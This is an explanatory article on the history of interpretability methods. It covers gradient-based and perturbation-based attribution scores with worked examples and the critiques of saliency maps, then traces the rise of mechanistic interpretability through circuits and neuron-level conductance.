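# From Post-Hoc Attribution to Mechanistic Interpretability: Which Methods Were Kept and Which Were Dropped

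## Attribution methods and the networks they were applied to

Attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by giving each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a number for how much it raised or lowered that output. Researchers built most of the standard methods between 2013 and 2017, largely for neural networks that label photographs, and for some years "explaining" a network usually meant running one of them. The words "interpretation" and "explanation" have since more often referred to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network represents and computes internally. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) ties this change to the arrival of large models pre-trained on broad data.

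Post-hoc attribution and mechanistic interpretability have separate literatures but share many methods. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compared methods that score a model's inputs with methods that score its internal parts. They found that both kinds work by changing an input or part and measuring the effect, taking gradients, or fitting a linear approximation. Many of the formulas work for neurons as well as pixels, though the arithmetic is easier to follow with pixels.

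### Activations, gradients and the parts of a transformer

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a chain of layers. Each number that a layer produces is an activation, and the unit that produces it is a neuron. A typical neuron multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change from input to input.

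An attribution method explains a single number, called the metric. For an image classifier, this is usually the score of one class. The gradient of the metric lists the rate at which the metric changes when each input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If the rate for x₁ is 4, raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the metric by about 0.04. Software computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, working from the output to the input and multiplying the rates of successive layers. The same pass also gives the gradient with respect to every intermediate activation.

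Language models are nearly all transformers, which have a few parts of their own. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each one. That vector starts off the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every later part of the network adds its output. The usual source for this picture is Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In the notation of *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), slightly simplified, the stream at position t after layer ℓ is

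h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + m(ℓ, t) + Σⱼ aⱼ(ℓ, t)

where m is the output of the layer's MLP and aⱼ is the output of its j-th attention head. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and consists of ordinary neurons like those described above. After the last layer, as *VISIT* (2023) sets out, a matrix converts the final position's vector into one number for each entry in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a researcher might choose as the metric the logit of "Paris", or the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome".

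Every component adds its output to the stream, so the state at any layer is a sum of component outputs. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) starts from this fact. A researcher can score or replace one term at a time. Attention also multiplies weights by the vectors they average, and both depend on the input. Attribution methods begin to give different results on products of this kind, and a function with a single product is enough to show why.

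### One small function, scored six ways

The function f = 3x₁ + x₁x₂ outputs 6 + 2 = 8 when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Most methods also need a baseline, a value that stands for "absent". Choosing one is much harder for a real model, but here it is (0, 0), where f is 0. That leaves 8 units of output to divide between the two inputs.

**Gradient.** The rates are 3 + x₂ = 4 for x₁ and x₁ = 2 for x₂. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), displayed such rates as images. They reasoned that in a linear model, the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute value of the gradient across the colour channels, and they called the result a saliency map.

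However, a gradient measures how quickly the output changes with an input, not how much of the output that input contributed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments whose value in ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The second investment has the larger gradient and is the better place for the next dollar. But if someone put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, $105,000 of the final $115,000 would come from the first.

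**Gradient times input.** This method multiplies each rate by its input, giving 4 × 2 = 8 and 2 × 1 = 2. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) described the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The scores add up to 10, more than the function's output.

The method can also miss an effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives x, the only input, a score of zero.

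**Integrated gradients.** Their remedy was to average the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the worked example, the line runs through the points (2α, α). The rate for x₁ along it is 3 + α, which averages 3.5, so the score for x₁ is 3.5 × 2 = 7. The rate for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so the score for x₂ is 1 × 1 = 1. The two scores sum to 8.

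The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues called completeness. As α grows, f changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Adding up this rate over the whole line gives f(x) − f(x′), and each score is one term of that total. In their example of a curve that flattens, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the change in f. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

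**Occlusion.** A more direct test replaces one input with the baseline, runs the model again and records the drop in output. Without x₁ the function gives 0, a drop of 8. Without x₂ it gives 6, a drop of 2. The result (8, 2) matches gradient times input only because f is linear in each variable when the other is fixed; with x₁² in the formula, the two methods would give different results. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used this test on photographs, sliding a grey square across the image and recording the classifier's output at every position. This requires one model run per position, and Ancona and colleagues found that the size of the square changes which regions stand out.

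**Shapley values.** Game theory has a rule, due to Lloyd Shapley, for dividing a joint cost or gain among players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, explain it as a procedure: put the inputs in a random order, switch them from baseline to actual value one at a time, and give each input the average change that it causes. If x₁ comes first it adds 6, and x₂ then adds 2. If x₂ comes first it adds nothing, and x₁ then adds 8. The averages are (7, 1). For n inputs the formula is

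φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The number of orders explodes quickly. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, so practical versions rely on sampling or other approximations.

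**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, started from the output score and passed it back one layer at a time. They called the quantity relevance and required its total to stay the same from layer to layer. If neuron k has relevance Rₖ, the neuron i that feeds it receives

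Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where a is an activation and w a weight. A neuron with relevance 4 that received +6 from one source and −2 from another passes 6 back to one and −2 to the other. In the worked example the final addition splits 8 into 6 for the term 3x₁ and 2 for the product x₁x₂. The rule stops there, since it covers weighted sums and not products of two inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues, in a related method named DeepLIFT, gave each factor half of such a term, and that convention leads to (7, 1) here. Transformers need further rules of this sort for attention. In a network built only from weighted sums and ReLUs, the same paper proved, basic LRP reduces to gradient times input if the biases count in the denominator.

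| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | rates, not shares |
| Gradient times input | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Occlusion | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Shapley values | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| LRP, with the product halved | 7 | 1 | 8 |

### Why the scores disagree

The term 3x₁ depends only on x₁, so every method that divides the output gives x₁ those 6 units. The methods differ on the remaining 2 units, which exist only when both inputs are present. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) shows that this pattern is general. It splits a network's output into effects of single inputs and effects of groups of inputs acting together, then works out how each method distributes the group effects. Occlusion gives the whole of a group effect to every member, so it counts the 2 units twice. Shapley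 values divide the effect equally among the members. Integrated gradients divide it in proportion to each variable's exponent.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on x₁x₂ in the table because both exponents are 1. They disagree on x₁²x₂, which equals 4 at the same point (2, 1). Integrated gradients attribute two thirds of that to x₁, and Shapley values attribute half. Sundararajan and Najmi give a larger example, the cube of x₁ + x₂ at (5, 1), where the output is 216. Integrated gradients split it 180 to 36, in the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, and Shapley values split it 170 to 46.

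Deng and colleagues proposed that a fair method should credit each input with the effect it has alone and divide each joint effect fully among the inputs that produce it. This rules out double counting, but integrated gradients and Shapley values both meet the requirement, and their results can differ considerably. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who had invented integrated gradients, conceded that a preference for either answer seemed "somewhat subjective".

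Several authors hoped that axioms would single out one method. The 2017 paper argued that among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the straight line treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims, and it argues for uniqueness from other sets of axioms. Researchers still study other paths, as in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025). Any path keeps completeness, but it may not treat interchangeable inputs alike. Shapley values also have a uniqueness theorem, but Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out that it assumes the output is already defined when some inputs are missing. Different definitions produce very different Shapley values.

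Attribution scores also have a limit that no axiom removes. Ancona and colleagues considered a test in which the scores for any group of inputs must add up to the drop in output when the whole group is removed. They proved that the methods they studied, including gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, pass for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly, and that in this case they all give the same scores. In the worked example, the scores must be 8 and 2 to match the effect of removing each input alone, but they must add up to 8, not 10, to match the effect of removing both.

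How much this matters depends on the network. In the same paper's experiments, a very shallow film-review classifier behaved almost linearly, and the methods gave the same results. On Inception V3, a deep image classifier, the gradient-based methods were often wrong even about whether a pixel raised or lowered the score.

### Post-hoc explanation and the image classifier

All of these methods are post-hoc: they explain a model after training and leave it unchanged. Bach and colleagues stressed that theirs worked on a classifier someone else had already trained. A large part of the appeal was that a team could keep its most accurate network and add the explanation later, without new labels or retraining.

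Image classifiers suited attribution methods unusually well. Davies and Khakzar connect the methods' rise to the dominance of supervised classification, where the natural question was why a model gave an input a particular label. Classifiers of that period gave one score per class, so the metric was obvious, and a black image was a plausible baseline. Pixels lie on a grid, so their attribution scores form a picture that anyone can compare with the original image.

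The maps contained information about where objects were in an image. Simonyan and colleagues used their saliency maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, with a network trained only on whole-image labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained for the task. When Zeiler and Fergus covered a Pomeranian's face in one photograph, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball", after the ball that was still visible. These results left open whether a persuasive map also shows how the network reached its answer, and some researchers later turned against the whole approach over that question.

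After image classifiers, researchers also applied input scoring to language models. *Noiser* (2025) proposes a new way to score a language model's input tokens and compares it with gradient times input, integrated gradients from an all-zero embedding, and occlusion. Input scoring suits language models less well than image classifiers because a language model makes a separate prediction for every token it produces, so a paragraph of output needs one set of scores per token.

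The word "feature" has different meanings in the two literatures. In work on attribution, it usually means an element of the input, and Zhang and colleagues give pixels and tokens as examples. In mechanistic interpretability, it usually means something inside the network, a direction or learned unit that represents, for example, a floppy ear. The terms "input feature" and "internal feature" distinguish the two. Zeiler and Fergus, who introduced occlusion, already used "feature" in the second sense, for units in the middle of their network, and found some that responded to dogs' faces and others to birds' legs. They also ran both kinds of analysis on a photograph of a car. The strongest internal feature in the fifth layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel.

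## Why some researchers turned away from scoring inputs

Critics of saliency maps made two separate complaints. The first was that the scores are unreliable, because a map can look convincing while depending very little on what the network has learned. The second was that even a correct score shows only where in the input the evidence lay, not what the network computed from it. A better scoring method could in principle fix the first problem, but the second applies to any method that only scores inputs.

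### Shifting the pixels

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared the maps of two networks that gave the same answers to the same pictures. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). To make the second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and changed the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. If w holds a neuron's weights and m is the constant added to the inputs, the new bias is

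b₂ = b₁ − w · m

The neuron's sum and every later activation then stay the same. Both networks were right 98.3% of the time. Kindermans and colleagues argued that the maps should match as well, a requirement they called input invariance.

A single neuron with weight 2 and bias 0 shows the problem. For a white pixel, with value 1, its output is 2, and gradient times input gives the pixel a score of 2 × 1 = 2. The shift subtracts 1 from every pixel value, so the white pixel becomes 0, and the bias rises to 2 to compensate. The output is still 2, but the score is now 2 × 0 = 0. A black pixel's score changes from 0 to −2. The gradient is 2 before and after the shift, so plain gradient maps passed this test. Layer-wise relevance propagation failed, as did integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline. Integrated gradients passed with a black image as the baseline, because that baseline shifts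 with the data.

The same researchers then looked for more damaging shifts. They could solve for a shift that made gradient times input produce any picture they chose as the "explanation". They used a drawing of a cat and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. Gradient times input, relevance propagation and integrated gradients with either baseline all produced an image of the cat as the explanation for the digit's classification.

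The cat in the saliency map is less damaging than it looks, because after such a shift neither zero nor uniform black represents an empty picture. Integrated gradients would return the original map if the baseline moved by the same amount as the data. Kindermans and colleagues noted that normalising the data could undo this particular shift, but that other transformations would need other fixes. They worried more about audio and text, where nobody would notice a similar distortion. They still called saliency methods valuable for building intuition about a network.

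### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a saliency map changes when the network loses everything it has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, with random numbers in 17 steps, working from the output towards the input. After each step they recomputed the map and measured how closely it still resembled the original. A map that stays much the same does not depend on what the network learned, so it cannot help anyone debug the network.

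In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of smaller image sets and trained networks on them until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They reasoned that if the explanation of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

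The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM scores regions of the image by weighting the activations of the last convolutional layer with their average gradients. Guided BackProp, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU, failed because its maps did not change no matter how many layers were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided BackProp maps together, failed for the same reason.

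With the weights of several blocks randomised, integrated gradients and gradient times input still produced maps in which a viewer could make out the bird in the photograph. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The bird stayed visible because both methods multiply by the input. For example, if four pixels have values 0, 0, 0.5 and 1 and gradients 3, −1, 2 and −2, the products are 0, 0, 1 and −2. With unrelated gradients of −2, 1, −1.5 and 1.8, the products are 0, 0, −0.75 and 1.8. The signs have flipped, but a picture of the absolute values has the same dark and bright spots, because it mostly shows the input.

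Even without multiplication by the input, a gradient map can trace outlines in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. Each pixel feeds nine neurons, and the gradient at that pixel is the sum of the filter weights connecting it to the active ones. In a flat patch, all nine neurons are in the same state, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge, the pattern of active neurons changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced images strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

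These tests can show that a method is unsuitable for a given purpose, but not that it is suitable. A map that changes with the weights may still misstate which parts of the input mattered. Later authors have sometimes concluded more from a pass than the test supports. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the weight test on a new image classifier, found low similarity between the maps before and after the weights were changed, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. Adebayo and colleagues said they did not mean their work as a verdict on existing methods, and hoped it would lead to more rigorous evaluation.

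### What a complete score leaves open

Both sets of experiments found problems with particular methods. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a result about a whole class of them. It covers every method that is complete, meaning its scores add up to the change in output, and linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular way of computing Shapley values, have both properties.

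The theorem concerns what users try to learn from such scores. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit rating would raise the predicted chance of approval. A doctor may want to know whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. Both questions are about what the model does close to one example. With only one input, a few lines of arithmetic show why a complete score cannot answer them. Take x = 1 and a baseline of 0:

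| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| 2x up to 0.5, then constant | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |

Completeness requires the score to be 1 in every row. The function bends between the baseline and the example, and moving that bend can produce any behaviour near the example with any score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

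Bilodeau and colleagues stated the result as a limit on how well a user can guess a model's behaviour from the score. The user applies some rule to the score to decide between two behaviours, such as whether the model's output rises or falls. For any rule, the worst success rate over all models whose output rises and the worst over all models whose output falls add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The proof requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood in question and a class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

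A worst case over all models might not matter for networks that people actually train, so the same researchers tested trained networks too. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three sets of small images, then compared the scores with how the output changed as they varied one input at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than chance on images.

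*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising, arguing that a linear summary can hardly capture a highly nonlinear model. This criticism is a little unfair, since the counterexamples of Bilodeau and colleagues need only a few straight pieces, like those in the table. The paper also gives its own proof that scores fail on simpler functions with one group of correlated inputs, and it proposes scoring groups of inputs instead.

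The scores in the table are also correct, since the output is 1 higher than at the baseline in all three cases. The mistake is to treat a share of that difference as a forecast of what a small change to the input would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example from a study of cancer trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment.

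### Where the evidence lay and what the network computed

Even if all these problems were solved, correct scores would not show how a function combines its inputs. The function 3x₁ + x₁x₂ from the worked example has integrated-gradients scores of 7 and 1 at the point (2, 1). The function 3.5x₁ + x₂ has the same scores and the same output of 8 there, but it only adds its weighted inputs, while the first function also multiplies them together.

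Computing scores at many points would distinguish those two functions, but not two networks that give identical outputs for every input through different internal steps. Sundararajan and colleagues made it an axiom that two such networks must receive identical scores. This is sensible when the goal is to divide an output among the inputs, since the division should not depend on how an engineer wired the network. But it also means the scores leave out differences in the internal steps, which researchers need to know about to understand how a network works.

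Chris Olah led research on the insides of image classifiers at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), he and several co-authors objected to pixels as the units of explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", that Olah coined it to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods, and that he has confirmed this more than once. They date its first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers began in March 2020. They write that interpretability in computer vision then mostly meant saliency, and that doubts about saliency were growing, partly because of the papers by Kindermans and Adebayo.

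Olah objected mainly that scoring inputs doesn't explain how a network computes its answer. In a November 2024 interview, printed in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he gave saliency maps as his example of work he would not call mechanistic. He said a principled saliency map might show which part of an image mattered for the answer "dog", but it would not show what algorithms the network runs. His group used the new term, mechanistic interpretability, "to try to draw that divide".

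Olah usually compares neural networks to software. A compiler turns a programmer's source code into a binary file that a machine can run. Training a network produces something like the binary with no source code behind it, as Olah (2023) explained to safety researchers in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. The weights correspond to the binary, the activations to the program's state while it runs, and neurons or combinations of neurons to its variables. Mechanistic interpretability aims to recover something like the missing source code. In this comparison, a saliency map would show a programmer which bytes of an input file affected the result.

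### The three claims of "Zoom In"

The opening article of the Circuits thread set out what such an analysis would have to assume. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims about neural networks and called them deliberately speculative:

1. **Features.** The basic unit of a network is the internal feature, which corresponds to a direction: a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and often just one neuron. People can study and understand these.
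2. **Circuits.** Weights connect internal features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. **Universality.** Similar internal features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

Most of the evidence came from one image classifier, InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that a family of its neurons detects curves. They generated images that made the neurons fire strongly, and these images showed curves. They looked at the photographs that activated the neurons most, tested the neurons on artificial curves at many angles, and rotated images until one neuron stopped firing and its neighbour started. They used the weights to work out how the network builds these neurons from simpler line and curve detectors, and checked that later neurons use them to detect circles and spirals. Finally, they set all the weights of a curve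 detector by hand, based on their understanding of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original.

Occlusion showed Zeiler and Fergus only that the wheel mattered most in their photograph of a car. In InceptionV1, the weights leading into a car-detecting neuron show that it responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Occlusion could not have revealed this rule from one photograph. The rule also applies to untested photographs and predicts what should happen if someone edits the weights. Olah and colleagues considered this testability the main scientific advantage of circuits, because a claim about a small circuit can turn out to be false. They accepted that such claims cover far less than the behaviour of a whole model.

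The claims were not equally well supported. Olah and colleagues admitted that their evidence for universality was anecdotal, since it consisted of a few simple detectors found in several image networks. The claim about features was complicated by neurons that respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 fired for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. InceptionV1 also had a clear car detector, but in the next layer the network spread the car information over neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and by 2023 Olah thought that the usefulness of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety might depend on solving it.

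### A stricter definition

The new term soon lost its edges. Saphra and Wiegreffe found it in use for research on causal mechanisms inside a network, for any study of a network's internals, for the work of one particular community, and for interpretability as a whole. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to restore a boundary. They define the field by the explanations it produces, which must have four properties:

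- **Model-level:** the explanation concerns the network itself, and not the surrounding software that samples its outputs, writes prompts or calls tools.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions that happen to predict its behaviour.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it follows the process step by step from cause to effect, without gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** evidence could show it to be wrong. The prediction about edited weights in *Zoom In* is of this kind.

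An input score can have most of these properties. Occlusion concerns the network itself, it intervenes on a real input, and a second run can contradict a claim based on it. It falls short on the third requirement because it links the input to the output and leaves out the causal steps between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a related distinction. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. A list of input scores has no intermediate steps to compare with those activations.

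Much of the work called mechanistic interpretability would not meet this standard. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that papers in the field rarely mention causality, and that requiring a complete chain from input to output would exclude most of the early results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not claim that research outside their definition lacks value.

### The case for input scores

The critics' own results do not rule out all input scores. The gradient and GradCAM passed both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests, and other methods have passed since. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) randomised every weight of its test network, and the maps from all the methods it compared degraded, as they should. But the network was simple and the images were synthetic, so this is a weaker test than the one on Inception v3.

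Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that, for a small enough change to an input, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to that change, while a complete and linear method can do no better than guessing. For larger changes, they recommended running the model many times on altered inputs, which is similar to occlusion but more systematic. They estimated that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten watermark pixels and catch more than 90% of real effects with no false alarms, provided that the model's output does not change too steeply. A hospital could use this method to check whether a classifier relies on a watermark, without having to identify a circuit.

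Looking inside a network does not guarantee a reliable explanation either. An explanation of what a neuron does can be as persuasive and as wrong as a saliency map. Researchers have since run randomisation tests on sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks now widely used to find internal features.

The idea that researchers broke with saliency methods also fits computer vision much better than language research. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, language-model researchers occasionally borrowed these methods but mainly studied model internals, such as the geometry of word vectors, the weights of attention heads and the behaviour of single neurons. They also trained probes, small classifiers that try to read a property such as grammatical structure from a layer's activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe's timeline dates the first BlackboxNLP workshop, devoted to this kind of research, to November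 2018, sixteen months before "Zoom In".

These researchers had also found a result like Adebayo's. Many early probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, which led to better controls and simpler probes. Some researchers had also begun to intervene on activations to test cause and effect. Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, is now a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020, although a popular guide to the field credited it to a 2022 paper.

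When the Circuits researchers turned from images to language models in 2021, they entered a field that already shared many of their aims. Few of them came from language research, and many published on forums and blogs that language researchers did not read, which led to complaints that they were reinventing existing work. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the newer community has since given up the distinction that gave it its name and now uses gradient-based attribution itself.

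## Early scores for neurons, channels and attention heads

In March 2018, two years before "Zoom In", Olah and six co-authors published *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in the online journal Distill. The paper applied gradient-based attribution to the internals of GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, the image classifier that "Zoom In" later analysed.

### From pixels to floppy ears

Olah and his co-authors had two objections to the usual saliency map. First, they doubted that pixels were the right things to score, because a pixel depends on the pixels around it for its meaning, changes value with brightness or contrast, and has little to do with an idea such as "Labrador retriever". Second, they found the map too limited. It shows the scores for one class at a time, doesn't let the reader look further into any one spot, and leaves out the hidden layers.

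"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" proposed scoring what the network had detected in the image. Each hidden layer of GoogLeNet produces a block of activations with three dimensions. Two are positions in the image, and the third lists the layer's detectors, called channels, each of which runs at every position. Adding up all channels' scores at each position shows where the layer's evidence lay, and adding up one channel's scores over all positions shows how much that detector mattered. To make the results readable, the paper paired the neurons with computer-generated images that make them fire strongly. A reader could then see that the network had detected a floppy ear and that this raised the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) explained this in a Google blog post that also announced Lucid, the software that generated the images.

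The scores came from a simple rule. A neuron's effect on the output F is its activation times the rate at which F rises with that activation:

score of neuron i = aᵢ × ∂F/∂aᵢ

This is gradient times input, applied to a hidden layer. If a floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 3, and the "Labrador retriever" score rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, the neuron's attribution score is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. F can also be a channel in a later layer instead of the network's final output, in which case the rule scores earlier channels for their effect on that channel. In the article's diagrams, a reader could click on a detector and see which detectors in the layer below had contributed most to it. This layer-to-layer attribution comes close to tracing a circuit, but its scores apply to a single image, while the weights that "Zoom In" examined are the same for every image.

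Olah and his co-authors altered the gradient for the maps of positions. GoogLeNet has max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small window, so the true gradient passes only to that activation. This filled the maps with noise and checkerboard patterns. Olah's group instead divided the gradient among the window's activations in proportion to their size, which cancelled out the checkerboards. If the activations are 5, 4, 1 and 0 and the incoming gradient is 2, the true gradients are 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the altered ones are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The altered version also credits activations that had no effect on the output, such as the 4 in this example, since lowering it to 3 would not change the output.

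Olah and his co-authors put little trust in any attribution method. They acknowledged recent evidence that many were unreliable, and wrote that a better one could easily replace theirs. They also worried that attribution might be "path-dependent", meaning that a neuron's share of the credit depends on the path the activations take from absent to present. In the worked example, 3x₁ + x₁x₂, x₁ adds 6 if it is introduced before x₂ and 8 if it is introduced after it.

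They saw little danger of path dependence between adjacent layers, because the mapping from one layer to the next is essentially linear. They thought it did not dominate the scores for layers further apart either, because in their experience attribution to high-level internal features near the output was much more consistent than attribution to the input. They gave no measurements to support this.

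Qiqi Yan, a co-author of the integrated gradients paper, was one of the article's three reviewers. In May 2018, two months after the article appeared, Yan and two colleagues published a paper in which they criticised the product of activation and gradient and presented their own score for hidden neurons.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, worked out how much of the attribution from integrated gradients flows through a particular neuron y. They called this amount the neuron's conductance:

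Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

The integral contains the rate at which input i changes the neuron, times the rate at which the neuron changes the output. By the chain rule, these products add up to ∂F/∂xᵢ over all the neurons in a layer. A layer's conductances therefore add up to F(x) − F(x′), as the integrated gradients of the inputs do.

Activation times gradient, like gradient times input, gives a score of zero once the output has levelled off. Conductance avoids this. Dhamdhere and colleagues pointed out that activation times gradient can also be far too high. In an example adapted from theirs, the baseline is 0, and the output is 0 until the activation y reaches 1 and y − 1 after that. When y is 1.1, the output and the conductance are both 0.1, but activation times gradient gives 1.1 × 1 = 1.1.

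Activation times gradient, the simpler score, did better on a real network than these cases suggest. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters (channels) from an Inception classifier one at a time and measured how far the top class's score fell. Over 100 images, the correlation with this drop was 0.79 for conductance, 0.92 for activation times gradient, and 0.07 for activation alone. They argued that the test favours activation times gradient because removing one filter is much like taking a gradient. This is a good reason not to use the test to judge how a method divides credit within a whole layer, but activation times gradient is still the better choice for predicting the effect of removing a single filter.

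Conductance did better in a second test, which used each method to choose the filters most useful for telling five classes of image apart. A classifier given only the top five filters was right 69% of the time with conductance and 57% with activation times gradient, averaged over four sets of classes. With 20 filters, the averages were 88% and 84%.

Conductance was slow to compute, which is why the removal test covered only 100 images. In July 2018, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over inputs is unnecessary. As α grows, the neuron's own activation changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂y/∂xᵢ. Putting dy/dα in place of that sum gives

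Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα

This is integrated gradients on the hidden layer, along the path that its activations follow as the input moves away from the baseline. A program can compute it by moving the input in small steps and multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in y. Researchers still use this version, and *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies it to models that rank search results.

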